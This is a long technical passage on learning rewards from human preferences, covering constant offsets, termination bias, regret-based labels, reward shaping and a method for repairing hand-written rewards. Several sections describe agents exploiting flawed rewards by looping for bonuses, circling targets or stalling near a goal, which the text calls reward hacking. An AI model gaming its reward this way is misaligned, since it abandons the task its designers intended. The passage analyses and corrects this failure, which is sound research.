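The previous section's results on 100 random delivery boards used datasets that included segments with early endings. Knox and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated labels on datasets without such segments. For each preference model and each kind of dataset, they picked the best of five learning rates on 30 boards, then replaced those boards with 30 new ones before the final test. Without separate tuning, a learning rate that suited only one kind of dataset could have produced a difference by itself.

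Without the early endings, learning from partial return did worse, while learning from regret did not appear to be affected. A constant large enough to change the best moves also changes which segments have the least regret, so the regret formula gives the labels a different probability. This protection is lost if the learner fits regret labels with the partial-return formula, as in the case that Knox and colleagues examined in 2023, because the constant then cancels again.

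The effect was larger with human labels. Knox and colleagues had 1,812 labels from 50 people for a single 10 by 10 delivery board, and both methods were near-optimal when trained on all of them. When they removed only the pairs with early endings, regret still scored 0.999, but partial return fell to −12.7, which is worse than random driving by nearly 13 times the best possible return. Endless driving can explain a loss of that size, because −1 per move adds up to −1,000 at a discount factor of 0.999. Crashing into a sheep loses only 50 points, which is too little to explain it. This is one dataset and one board, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

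#### Two objections to the repair

Knox and colleagues make two objections to their own repair. The first is that the experimenter supplies the zero from knowledge of the task, not from the labels, which makes the problem easier than learning a reward from preferences alone.

Their other objection is that zero may be the wrong value. They apply it only after the end of an episode to limit the damage, but a person may not value that time at zero, since finishing might free the van for another delivery. Suppose a labeller values each move after the end at 2. The true gap between the fastest and slowest arrivals in the table is then 14 − 8 = 6. A learner that fixes that value at zero can match this gap only with an offset of −2, which makes the reward for each ordinary move −3. The van still drives to the goal from four moves away, but it would choose an adjacent failure cell from seven moves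 away.

That behaviour might suit the labeller if the van goes on to earn 2 per move, but if the van stops, it has failed for a reward it never receives. Simulated labels cannot test this objection if the program that produces them also assigns zero reward to the time after the end.

### What other repairs assume

Researchers had been choosing the constant in other ways for years, often without discussing how their choice affected the task. Christiano and colleagues, for example, normalised rewards to have zero mean, which did no harm because their episodes had a fixed length.

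Normalising makes an average move worth exactly as much as having finished, so on the board with the failure cell, the agent's goal would depend on its recent behaviour. Suppose the average covers 100 moves, of which 90 are ordinary. If the other ten are eight arrivals and two failures, the average true reward is −0.2. Subtracting it leaves ordinary moves at −0.8, and the agent heads for the goal. If the other ten are two arrivals and eight failures, the average is −1.1, ordinary moves end up at +0.1, and the agent wanders forever. An untrained agent that starts next to a failure cell will tend to produce the second kind of data.

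Another option is to bound the output with a tanh function at the end of the network, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. With noiseless labels, fitting pushes the goal towards 1 and the failure cell towards −1, with ordinary moves between them. Comparisons with the goal push ordinary moves down and comparisons with the failure cell push them up, so ordinary moves end above zero if failures appear in more of the labelled pairs than arrivals do. This method implicitly assumes that finishing is worth zero, the midpoint of the range, and where the other rewards fall around that midpoint depends partly on which segments the experimenter collected.

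Knox and colleagues also mention L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of a model's weights. If there is one weight for each kind of move, and the penalty is too weak to shrink the gaps between them, it sets the offset so that the weights sum to zero. They are then −2.33 for an ordinary move, 8.67 for the goal and −6.33 for failure, and the agent in the example still goes to the goal.

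If the reward model instead has one weight per cell, on a board with 20 ordinary cells, one goal and three failure cells, the same penalty gives each ordinary cell a reward of +0.04. Without discounting, the agent then never finishes. This reward comes from the experimenter's assumption that small numbers are more plausible than large ones, and neither the task nor the labels require it. The way the reward model represents the board determines which numbers the penalty counts.

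Forcing every episode to have a fixed horizon removes the effect of the offset, but someone still has to decide what happens between reaching the goal and the end of the episode. If the agent waits with a true reward of zero, the task stays much the same. Knox and colleagues describe their fix as a version of this with an infinite horizon.

If the board restarts after each arrival, the task can change. Suppose a second goal, worth 3, is one move away from the start. In a single trip the distant goal is better, returning 7 instead of 3. In a 20-move episode with restarts, the agent can make five trips to the distant goal for a total of 35 or twenty trips to the near one for a total of 60. Knox and colleagues found that researchers often force a fixed horizon, but knew of none who had justified it as a remedy for the unknown constant. They recommend that researchers explain what bias the choice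 introduces.

#### Forcing the reward to be negative

When the task is to reach a goal quickly, an experimenter can rule out positive rewards. Verma and Metcalf (2022), in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, tried this on an 8 by 8 grid. The agent starts in the top-left corner and should reach the bottom-right corner as fast as possible. The true reward is minus the number of moves from the agent to the goal, and a program labeled as preferred whichever segment had the lower average distance. They used 40 labels on segments of eight steps, except when they varied the amount of data.

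They compared PEBBLE, an existing preference-learning algorithm, with their own method, PRIOR, which adds two terms to the loss. One term gives more reward to states that help a separate network predict where the agent goes next, and the other gives more to states that help a second network predict the label. PRIOR can work from the agent's raw observations or from eight symbols, each recording whether the agent is at a particular edge or corner.

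With 40 labels, PEBBLE correctly learned lower rewards further from the goal, but made all of them positive. It needed at least 96 labels to reach the required result. With 40 labels, PRIOR learned negative rewards and a policy that reached the goal. With segments of 3 or 5 steps, neither method recovered the reward or reached the goal. With segments of 8 or 12 steps, only PRIOR's rewards were negative everywhere.

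It isn't clear why PRIOR got the sign right. Both of its extra terms pass the rewards through a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares of a total, and adding a constant to every number leaves the shares unchanged. So on segments of equal length, nothing in the loss favours negative rewards over positive ones. The sign may have come from the bounds on the output, which ran from −1 to 1, or from the starting weights. Verma and Metcalf call the investigation preliminary and do not report how many times they repeated each run.

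They then limited both methods' rewards to between −1 and 0 by outputting (tanh(x) − 1)/2, where x is the network's unbounded score. Both methods now produced the optimal policy. PRIOR's reward was still closer to the true one, with a distance of 0.54 compared with 0.82 for PEBBLE, using a measure that ignores added constants.

PEBBLE's agent thus behaved perfectly even though its reward model matched the true reward poorly. On this board, forcing rewards to be negative is enough to solve the task without any labels. If x is zero everywhere, the formula gives every move a reward of −0.5, so an agent trained on it takes the shortest route to the only exit, which is the goal. On the board with the failure cell, the same flat reward makes failing worth −0.5 and reaching the goal worth −2, so the agent learns to enter the failure cell. Forcing rewards to be negative can help when ending the episode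 means success, but it is risky when the episode can also end in failure.

### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

A closely related problem occurs in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. A classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert, and the agent's reward rises with D. One common formula for the reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and another, log D, is never positive. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) observed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that these methods implicitly assign zero reward after an episode ends. The first formula therefore favours prolonging the episode and the second favours ending it, whatever the expert did.

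In Kostrikov and colleagues' smallest example, the expert makes two moves to reach a goal. An agent could instead go back after the first move and repeat it before finishing. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the first formula, this detour earns more reward unless the reward for the first move is about 50 times smaller than the reward for the last. A fully trained discriminator would make it only about a third smaller. The bias can also make a method look better than it is. On Hopper, a simulated hopping robot whose episode ends if it falls into a bad pose, they used a discriminator that had learned nothing and always output D = 0.5. The agent still earned about a third of the expert's reward.

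*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) measured both biases in grid worlds. The table gives success rates over three training runs with 20 test episodes each. On the empty board, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In the door task, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. In the lava task, touching lava ends the episode in failure.

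| Reward | Empty board | Four doors | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D, always negative | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| log 0.5, a negative constant with nothing learned | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| learned reward after the end | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D), either sign | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The negative constant solves the empty board perfectly, much as it would solve the grid of Verma and Metcalf. It does far worse with four doors, because the agent goes to the nearest one whatever its colour. (The paper's text puts the success rate there at 0.25, which is what chance would give.)

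The fourth row shows Jena and colleagues' own implementation of the repair that Kostrikov and colleagues proposed. It learns the reward after the episode ends from the demonstrations instead of fixing it at zero. Jena and colleagues argue that this works poorly with several exits because they all lead to the same absorbing state. If the expert always ends up there, that state gets a high reward, which can outweigh any difference between a good exit and a bad one. Fixing the reward at zero, as Knox and colleagues do, avoids this problem because the return includes the reward for moving into the exit but nothing after it.

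Jena and colleagues prefer the formula in the last row, which can penalise moves unlike the expert's and reward those that resemble them. Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that, early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes an untrained agent from the expert, so nearly all the formula's rewards are negative and the agent learns to end its episodes early. They saw this as a problem in tasks that reward survival, but all five grid worlds in Jena and colleagues' paper reward finishing.

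## When labels reflect good decisions but are read as reward

On the 100 delivery boards, every learner used the formula that matched its labels. Outside such experiments, most learners assume that labels follow partial return, however the labeller actually chooses. That assumption is false if the labels follow segment regret, which is the expected return that a segment's moves give up. Knox and colleagues argue in an October 2023 preprint, revised for the March 2024 AAAI proceedings, that such a learner estimates the optimal advantage and then uses it as if it were the reward.

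### One formula, two readings

Both preference models give each move a number g(s, a), add these up over each segment to get G = Σ g(s, a), and put the difference between the two segments' totals through the logistic formula. The number g is the true reward if the labeller compares partial returns, and the optimal advantage if the labeller compares regrets, because a segment's negative regret is Σ A(s, a). The fitting algorithm runs identically in both cases, adjusting g until the predicted probabilities match the labels, and only the experimenter's name for the result, reward or advantage, differs.

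On the nine-cell board, moving up from a2 to a3 and moving back down both have a true reward of −1, but their advantages are 0 and −2 respectively. Given enough stochastic regret labels, a learner that assumes partial return will therefore learn a reward for moving down that is 2 points lower than the reward for moving up. This difference is wrong, but it steers the agent towards the goal.

### Why an exact advantage is a safe reward

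Suppose the learner recovers the advantage perfectly and an agent then trains on it as a reward. No move earns more than zero, because no move is better than the best one, so no policy can have a positive return. Every cell also has at least one move that earns exactly zero. An agent that always picks such a move has a return of zero, which is the highest possible, so the value of every cell under this new reward is zero. The action value is then

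Q(s, a) = A(s, a) + γ × 0 = A(s, a)

The best moves under the new reward are those with an advantage of zero, and these are the best moves under the true reward too. (There is an exception when γ = 1. If a van can circle between two coins at no cost, circling forever also earns zero, although the van never arrives. Any discount factor below 1 removes the exception.)

The discount factor multiplies zero in this formula, so the agent learns the same policy whatever value the experimenter chooses, whereas with a true reward the choice often affects the policy. The agent also doesn't need to look ahead, because the number for each move already takes the rest of the episode into account. Knox and colleagues show that the exact advantage is the reward produced by a kind of reward shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell recommended in 1999 because it makes learning easy.

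The agent can act greedily without any training, by taking the move with the highest learned number in each cell. Knox and colleagues consider this the simpler and better use of the learned function when labels follow regret.

An advantage is still a poor substitute for a reward if the board changes. Suppose someone builds a wall between a3 and b3 on the nine-cell board, so an agent that tries to move right from a3 stays where it is. The old advantage of that move is zero, so the agent can push against the wall forever and earn the highest possible return. This happens whether it acts greedily on the advantages or trains on them as a reward. An agent with the true reward would lose a point for each push and learn to go round. Knox and colleagues also give better generalisation to changed transitions as a reason to want a reward function.

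### Loops that earn too much or too little

A learner with limited data learns only an approximation, in which the best move in a cell may have a value slightly above or below zero. These errors don't affect a greedy agent as long as the approximation ranks the moves within each cell correctly. But an agent that trains on the function as a reward sums the values over an episode, errors included, and it can repeat some moves any number of times.

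Knox and colleagues therefore look at loops, which are segments that start and end in the same cell. With exact advantages and no discounting, the cell values cancel around a loop, so its advantages sum to the true reward of its moves. For example, the loop from a2 to a3 and back has advantages of 0 and −2, and each move has a true reward of −1. The more negative a loop's true reward, the larger the error needed to make its learned total positive. For the loop between a2 and a3, the learned advantages must be more than 1 too high on average. A loop between two coins has a true reward of 0, so any upward error is enough.

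A corridor with two cells, x and y, shows what can go wrong. From x the agent can only go to y. From y it can go back to x or leave the corridor, which ends the episode. Suppose first that leaving earns 10 and any other move earns −1, so the agent should leave. The first row of the table gives the exact advantages for this task, and the other two rows give possible results of a poor fit.

| Function | x to y | y to x | Leave | One lap | Greedy agent | Agent trained on it as reward |
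|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 | leaves | leaves |
| Too high | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | leaves | never leaves |
| Too low | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1 | never leaves | leaves |

With the function that is too high, the greedy agent behaves correctly because leaving is still the best-scoring move in y. The agent trained on that function as a reward earns 50 points from 100 laps and would earn more by continuing. The function that is too low also ranks the moves in y in the wrong order, so the greedy agent goes back and forth indefinitely. Training on it as a reward happens to correct the mistake, since each lap loses a point and leaving loses only 0.8.

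If ordinary moves earn +1 instead of −1, the agent should stay in the corridor for as long as possible. The two poor functions lead to the same behaviour as before, but greedy action is now right with the low function and wrong with the high one.

Knox and colleagues tested the two-by-two prediction that follows from this. Each entry is the use of the learned function that should do at least as well as the other use.

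| | Best true policy ends the episode | Best true policy never ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Some loop earns a positive total | act greedily | train on it as reward |
| Every loop earns a negative total | train on it as reward | act greedily |

In both the preprint and the published version, all four entries in the paper's table are reversed, which contradicts the argument beside the table. The reasoning assumes deterministic moves and no discounting. Knox and colleagues expect the effect to weaken as discounting increases.

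### The test on 90 small grids

The boards for this test had only 3 to 10 cells, one of them a success cell worth 0, 1.5 or 10. On 60 boards an ordinary move lost a point, so ending the episode was always best. On the other 30 an ordinary move gained a point, so it was best to continue forever. Knox and colleagues generated regret labels for each board in 12 ways, varying the number of labels (10, 100 or 1,000), the segment length (one or two moves) and whether the labels had noise, for a total of 1,080 runs.

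In 1,005 of the runs, acting greedily on the function and training on it as reward gave equally good results. In 73 of the 75 runs where the results differed, the difference was in the predicted direction. In the other two, both uses were near-optimal and differed by less than 0.1. The count of 73 is presumably based on the argument about loops, not on the table as printed.

A split of 73 to 2 is far too uneven to be luck, even though runs on the same board are not independent. It is weaker evidence as a test of a prediction, because the hypothesis came from a detailed analysis of 90 small grids, apparently the same ones. The argument about loops is close to a proof anyway, at least without discounting. The prediction covers only the direction of a difference, but the runs also give a rough idea of how often the problem affects the score, which is about 7% of the time on tiny boards, many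 of them with very few labels.

Knox and colleagues also checked the theory by subtracting the highest learned number in each cell from every number in that cell, so that the best move was always worth zero. The two uses then performed identically on 90 small grids, as expected from the proof. They advise against this correction in practice because it is justified only if the labels follow regret, and anyone confident of that can act greedily on the learned numbers instead.

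### Adding moves after the end

The previous section described a repair for constant offsets, in which some segments continue into an absorbing state whose reward is fixed at zero. Knox and colleagues tested the same repair here on 30 boards from the delivery experiments, using three-move segments. The learner had a separate number for every move in every cell, up to about 600 on the largest boards, whereas the earlier reward models had six weights. That partly explains why the datasets were larger, starting at 300 labels.

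With noiseless labels, adding moves after the end significantly improved the agents that trained on the learned function as a reward, at every dataset size except 300 (p < 0.0007). Stochastic labels gave a similar result. Greedy agents hardly changed. Their only significant difference was at 30,000 noiseless labels (p = 0.04), which is weak evidence given the several dataset sizes tested. The figure caption attributes the improvement to the greedy agents, but the main text and the theory both point to the other group. On their conference poster, Knox and colleagues describe performance without the added moves as potentially "catastrophically poor".

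The repair also moved the highest learned number in each cell closer to zero. This effect grew with more labels, but the number never reached zero. The reported p-values, some below 10⁻⁵⁷, are too small to have come from 30 boards, so the test must have counted every cell as a separate observation. Cells on one board share a learned function and much of its error, so these p-values overstate the evidence, although the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt.

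Fixing the value at zero is easier to justify here than for labels based on partial return, where a labeller may value the time after the episode ends. In an absorbing state, every move leads to the same place with the same reward, so every move has an advantage of zero, however much the labeller values that time.

Regret labels also determine the offset more precisely than noiseless partial-return labels, which could only narrow it to a range. Take one segment with two good moves followed by arrival at the goal, and another that arrives at once and then spends two moves in the absorbing state. Neither contains a mistake, so the program records a tie. A learned function with an offset of c on real moves scores them 3c and c, and the loss for a tie is lowest when the scores are equal, which requires c = 0. After the repair, the remaining error is mostly uneven, with some cells too high and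 others too low because the data are limited.

### Faster learning from the wrong function

So far, the agents trained on the learned function could compute their policies directly from the board. But Q-learning estimates action values by trial and error, so it matters how easy a reward is to learn from. Knox and colleagues ran Q-learning on 100 boards with three rewards: the true reward, the exact advantage, and an advantage learned from 100,000 noiseless regret labels. They measured the area between each learning curve and a perfect score, where a smaller area means faster learning.

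As the theory predicts, Q-learning was faster with the exact advantage than with the true reward. It was faster still with the learned advantage, which the theory does not predict. This may be because Knox and colleagues tuned Q-learning's settings on ten learned advantage functions, choosing settings that led to an optimal policy with each. The tuning favours the learned function over the other two, so the size of its lead over the true reward is hard to interpret. Acting greedily on the learned function beat all three versions of Q-learning, since it needs no trial and error.

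The comparison also leaves out the work of producing the labels. Each board had to be solved to label it, so some of the work that the agent saved had already been done.

### Harmless on average, arbitrary in the single case

Knox and colleagues draw two conclusions that seem to conflict. In the preprint, they write that the mistake is "not ruinous to performance when averaged over many instances of learning". The published version says that it is "typically not ruinous", provided variable-horizon tasks are dealt with. Both versions also warn that an arbitrary bias towards or away from ending the episode often arises, even when the data include moves after the end.

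The two are compatible because the pull toward finishing does harm only when it opposes the task. If the goal is to arrive somewhere, an agent pulled too strongly toward finishing will often do well, and may do better than a greedy agent that gets stuck. The average therefore depends on the mix of grids the experimenter chose, and two-thirds of the 90 small grids rewarded finishing.

The result also depends on how the experimenter averages returns. Knox and colleagues count any normalised return below −1 as −1 in their plots of mean performance, because an agent that never finishes can score −1,000 or −10,000. Suppose 29 boards score a perfect 1 and one scores −1,000. The mean is 0.93 with this floor and about −32 without it. The floor sensibly keeps one board from dominating the mean, but it also makes a rare and complete failure look modest. That failure matters to someone with a single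 task to solve, who gets the result for that task rather than the average.

On a small grid, an experimenter can look for loops with a positive total reward before training the agent and check whether the task is supposed to end. But Knox and colleagues have not worked out what makes the best loop's total positive or negative in a given run, and they warn designers not to rely on this measure.

Acting greedily avoids the pull altogether, and with regret labels it is clearly the better choice. It fails if the labels follow partial return, because the learned function then estimates the reward itself and a greedy agent picks the move with the highest immediate reward. In a1 on the nine-cell board, every available move has a true reward of −1, so this agent has no basis for choosing a move toward the goal. An agent that trains on the function as a reward can find the goal under either labelling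 rule, provided the offset is controlled. In the preprint, Knox and colleagues count this as an advantage of assuming partial return, and it is a fairly strong one for an experimenter who doesn't know how the labeller decides.

Knox and colleagues also interpret how companies fine-tune chatbots, though their grid experiments don't test this interpretation. In the methods behind ChatGPT and Llama 2, a learned function scores a whole response, and training treats each response as if the conversation ended there. This amounts to a discount factor of zero, which is an odd choice if the scores are rewards that should add up over many turns. If annotators instead judge how good a decision each response was, the scores are advantages, and choosing the highest-scoring response is right for the whole conversation. The algorithm is the same under both readings, so its success can't show which is correct.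 On their poster, Knox and colleagues phrase the idea as a question. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) builds on the regret account with a method that learns from human feedback without reinforcement learning. Knox and his co-author Scott Niekum also worked on that paper, so it is not an independent check of the idea.

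## Extra reward terms: harmless, misleading and corrective

Besides a constant offset, a reward can contain extra terms that vary from cell to cell. Designers often add them because an agent learns slowly when it receives no reward until it reaches a distant goal.

### A bonus for a waypoint

Suppose a designer wants the agent on the nine-cell board to pass through a3, and adds a bonus whenever it enters that cell from another. An ordinary move still has a reward of −1. Each lap from a2 to a3 and back takes two moves, so it loses 2 points and gains one bonus. A bonus of 1.5 does no harm here, since a lap still loses half a point overall. The bonus only breaks the tie in a1 between two equally good routes.

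With a bonus of 3, each lap between a2 and a3 gains a point. The route from a1 through a3 to the goal now has a return of 10, but an agent that repeats this lap passes 10 within a dozen laps and continues to gain, so the best policy never reaches the goal. Discounting raises the threshold for the bonus from 2 to 1 + γ + 10(1 − γ²), which is 3.8 at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 2.2 at 0.99. If bumping into the edge of the board counted as entering a3, the agent could stay there and collect the bonus on every move, so without discounting any bonus above 1 would be enough to keep it from the goal.

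*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes two real cases. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal without reaching it. In a boat race that rewarded hitting targets along the course, the agent circled through the same targets and never completed a lap.

### Why a potential cancels

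Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added term and proved which form is safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward of each move:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state the move leads to. Along a path, the potential of every state in the middle appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. The discounted sum over T moves is therefore

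Σ γᵏ [γΦ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential, Φ(s₀), is the same whatever the agent does. The other term shrinks to zero in an endless task if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In an episodic task, the designer removes it by giving every terminal state a potential of zero. Every policy's return from a given state then changes by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

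The designer turns the waypoint bonus into a potential on the nine-cell board, where γ = 1, by setting Φ(a3) = 3 and every other potential to zero. Entering a3 still adds 3 points, but leaving it now subtracts 3.

| Path | True return | With a bonus of 3 | With a potential of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, a3, b3, c3 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| a1, b1, c1, c2, c3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| a2, a3, a2 (one lap) | −2 | 1 | −2 |
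| 100 laps | −200 | 100 | −200 |

The agent no longer gains a net reward from going around the loop, but it still gets an early signal when it reaches a3. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against claiming that a loop produces no shaping reward at all, because single moves within it can still have a positive one.

The condition on terminal states matters because no later move subtracts the last potential, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. On the earlier board, where the goal returned 7 and the failure cell −5, a potential above 12 in the failure cell would make failing the best choice. A constant offset c does harm in the same way because, with γ below 1, it equals the shaping term produced by giving every state, including the absorbing state, a potential of −c/(1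 − γ).

The theorem also has a converse, restated in *Robusta* (2021): if an added term is not a change in potential, then for some transitions and some true reward, no policy that is optimal with the term is optimal without it. Such a term can still be harmless on some boards. The bonus of 1.5 was harmless with a penalty of 1 per move, but if the penalty were only 0.5, the agent could gain reward by moving in a loop.

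A reward model that has accidentally learned a potential-based shaping term gives individual cells the wrong rewards but still leads to the right behaviour. Partial-return labels can reveal the error, because the term changes a segment's score by the difference in potential between its last and first cells. Labels based on segment regret can't, because the state values of those two cells shift by the same amounts and cancel this change.

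### Means treated as ends

The state values make a good potential, and the resulting reward is the optimal advantage. Rewarding the agent with the value of each state it enters, without subtracting the value of the state it leaves, can ruin its behaviour. Marklund and colleagues describe this as confusing an instrumental goal, which is a means to something else, with a terminal goal, which a person wants for its own sake. In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she does so for her health, an assistant that concludes she likes the taste will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

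They define the mixture precisely. A learned reward r̂ mixes the true reward r with the state value V to degree β, between 0 and 1, if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

for some positive c and some constant k. Their task never ends and the agent maximises its average reward per move, so neither c nor k affects which policy is best. In such a task, V measures how much more than the average the agent can expect to collect after starting in a given state.

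Such a mixture can come from a designer who rewards progress, or from preference labels. Suppose the labeller judges a segment by its partial return plus the value of its last state. When two moves from the same state lead to states s and s′, the labeller's choice depends on V(s) − V(s′). A learner that assumes the labeller uses partial return alone attributes this difference to the rewards of s and s′. If unlimited comparisons of this kind link all the states, the learned reward equals V plus a constant, so β = 1.

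For two moves from the same cell on a deterministic board, these labels are the same as regret labels. Knox and colleagues showed that a learner that misreads regret labels can end up with the optimal advantage, which is safe to use as a reward if it is exact. The outcome differs here because their reward model had a number for every move in every cell, so it could penalise stepping back from a good cell. A reward model with only one number per state rewards the agent for being in a good state however it got there.

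#### The three-state example

The example has a common state with reward 0, an instrumental state with reward −1 and a terminal state with a large reward M. In the first two, the agent can stay or try to move to the next state. The move succeeds with a small probability ε from the common state and always succeeds from the instrumental state. After one step in the terminal state, the agent returns to the common state.

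With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the values that Marklund and colleagues use in their diagram, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 15 steps in the common state and one in each of the others. It earns 19 points every 17 steps, or 1.12 per step. An agent that stops in the instrumental state earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

If the common state has a value of 0, the instrumental state has a value of 16.76 and the terminal state 18.88. The instrumental state is worth almost as much as the terminal state because an agent there has already done the hard part of getting to the terminal state. The table shows the effect of adding more of this value to the reward.

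| Mixture β | Reward in instrumental state | Reward in terminal state | Learned average, moving on | Learned average, staying | True average of the chosen policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 19.89 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 0.15 | 1.66 | 19.83 | 1.26 | 1.66 | −1 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 18.88 | 2.10 | 16.76 | −1 |

The switch comes at a mixture of about 12.6%. The terminal state still has by far the larger reward, but the agent can visit it only once every 17 steps, while it can collect the smaller reward on every step.

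The threshold falls as the prize becomes larger and rarer. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, the best policy earns 1.00 per step, close to the earlier figure, but a mixture of 0.2% is enough to stop the agent in the instrumental state. In the extended version of the paper, Marklund and colleagues (2025) prove that any mixture, however small, can do this. For a mixture of at least β, an ε below β/3 and an M above 9/β² are sufficient. These conditions are far from tight, since they require a prize above 90,000 when β is 1%.

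When the learner mistakes value for reward completely, almost any prize that makes the trip worthwhile is enough to get the agent stuck. With ε = 1/15, the trip is worth making only if M is above 1, and the agent gets stuck if M is above 1.08. Marklund and colleagues expect longer segments to produce a mixture instead of the pure value and say that the agent would still get stuck, but they don't prove this.

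#### Where the mixture does harm

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to the mixture: the agent can't return often to states with high reward, and it can often visit states with high value but a reward well below average.

A grid whose goal ends the episode has both properties. On the nine-cell board, b3 has a value of 10 and the reward for entering it is −1. If the learned reward for a move is (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value of the next cell, a move that ends in b3 earns −1 + 11β, which is positive when β is above 1/11. Without discounting, an agent in b3, one step from the goal, can then accumulate unlimited reward by bumping against the top edge forever.

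The main real case Marklund and colleagues give is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of going on to the key. A video of the run shows that the learned reward was high as the agent climbed. This fits their account, but it is a single observation made after the fact, and the paper contains no experiment that varies the mixture. They also expect their exact definition to be too strict for real reward models. The three-state example proves that a small mixture can be disastrous, but how often this happens in practice is an open question.

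### Repairing a hand-written reward

A learned added term can also correct a reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, presents a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It keeps a flawed hand-written reward and learns a correction g for individual moves:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_hand(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

In each round, an agent trains on the current repaired reward. The labeller then compares its episodes with those of a reference policy, which might come from a few demonstrations or from an older system. The learner refits g, a neural network, to all the labels so far. Its loss has three parts:

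loss = L_pref + λ₁ · mean over agreeing pairs of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] + λ₂ · mean over disagreeing pairs of g(τ_preferred)²

L_pref is the usual cross-entropy loss for the repaired reward, τ is an episode, and g(τ) is the discounted sum of the corrections in it. A pair is "agreeing" if the original hand-written reward and the labeller rank its two episodes in the same order. The λ₁ term discourages corrections in those pairs. In disagreeing pairs, the λ₂ term favours lowering the score of the worse episode over raising the score of the better one. This suits a reward that is too high in some places, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider typical of reward hacking. In the experiments, both weights are 10 divided by the number of agreeing pairs, so the penalties weaken as labels accumulate.

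For example, suppose that with the waypoint bonus of 3, the agent loops between a2 and a3 while the reference policy goes through a3 to the goal. Both enter a3, but only the looping agent steps back to a2. The penalties therefore push the learner to correct that step, and any correction below −1 removes the incentive to loop. The agent may then find the matching loop between a3 and b3, which the next round of labels can correct in the same way.

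If the hand-written reward is wrong in only one place, a single label can be enough to correct it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a choice among n options in which the reward ranks a bad option first and the best one second. One comparison with the reference policy moves the bad option down and leaves the best one ranked first. A learner that uses the same update rule but picks pairs at random needs n/2 comparisons on average.

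#### The regret guarantee

The main guarantee applies to a variant that keeps a set of policies that could still be optimal given the labels. It compares the agent with the reference policy only if both are in the set and the comparison would be informative enough. Otherwise, it compares the two policies in the set whose difference is most uncertain.

The proof assumes that an episode's true return is a weighted sum of d known features, that labels follow the logistic formula applied to true returns, and that the weights and features have known limits, W and B. If the transitions are also known, then with high probability the total policy regret over T rounds, meaning the true return lost compared with the best policy, is at most on the order of

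C₁(κ√λ·W + κ√d + BW√d)·√(Td)

up to logarithmic factors. C₁ is the tolerance used in the check, λ is a regularisation setting, and κ is large if the logistic curve is nearly flat for some possible returns. Because the bound grows with the square root of T, four times as many rounds only double it, and the average loss per round falls towards zero. A similar bound holds when the transitions are unknown, with extra terms for the numbers of states and moves and the length of an episode.

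Pacchiano and colleagues had proved the same bound, up to constants, in 2023 for a method without a hand-written reward, so the theorem doesn't show that the hand-written reward saves any labels. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the variant on three random tasks with six states each, regret grew more slowly than the square root of T. But they had to shrink the theorem's margin of uncertainty, because the full-size margin never ruled out any policy.

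The main experiments leave out the check, so this guarantee doesn't cover them. A separate theorem for the simpler method shows that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. But the theorem assumes noiseless regret labels for every possible pair of episodes, whereas the experiments used stochastic labels based on returns.

#### One grid and three simulators

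A program produced all the labels in the experiments. Only the tomato task is a grid task.

| Task | Flaw in the hand-written reward | Moves per episode | Labels per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid | pays for visiting a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | 100 | 361 |
| Motorway traffic | rewards average speed, so the controlled cars block the on-ramp | 300 | 361 |
| Insulin dosing | puts the cost of treatment before health | 5,760 | 1,521 |
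| Pandemic lockdowns | leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | 192 | 6,241 |

After two rounds, repair did substantially better than all the other methods on every task except traffic, where it matched learning a reward from scratch. In a later analysis with nine runs per method, it did significantly better than every other method in at least one round on the other three tasks, and no other method did significantly better than it once labelling had begun. Two rounds on the tomato grid take 722 labels. These come from only 76 episodes, because in each round the program compares each of the agent's 19 episodes with each of the reference policy's 19. Two rounds on the pandemic task take more than 12,000 labels, so even this reduced number is more than most people could supply.

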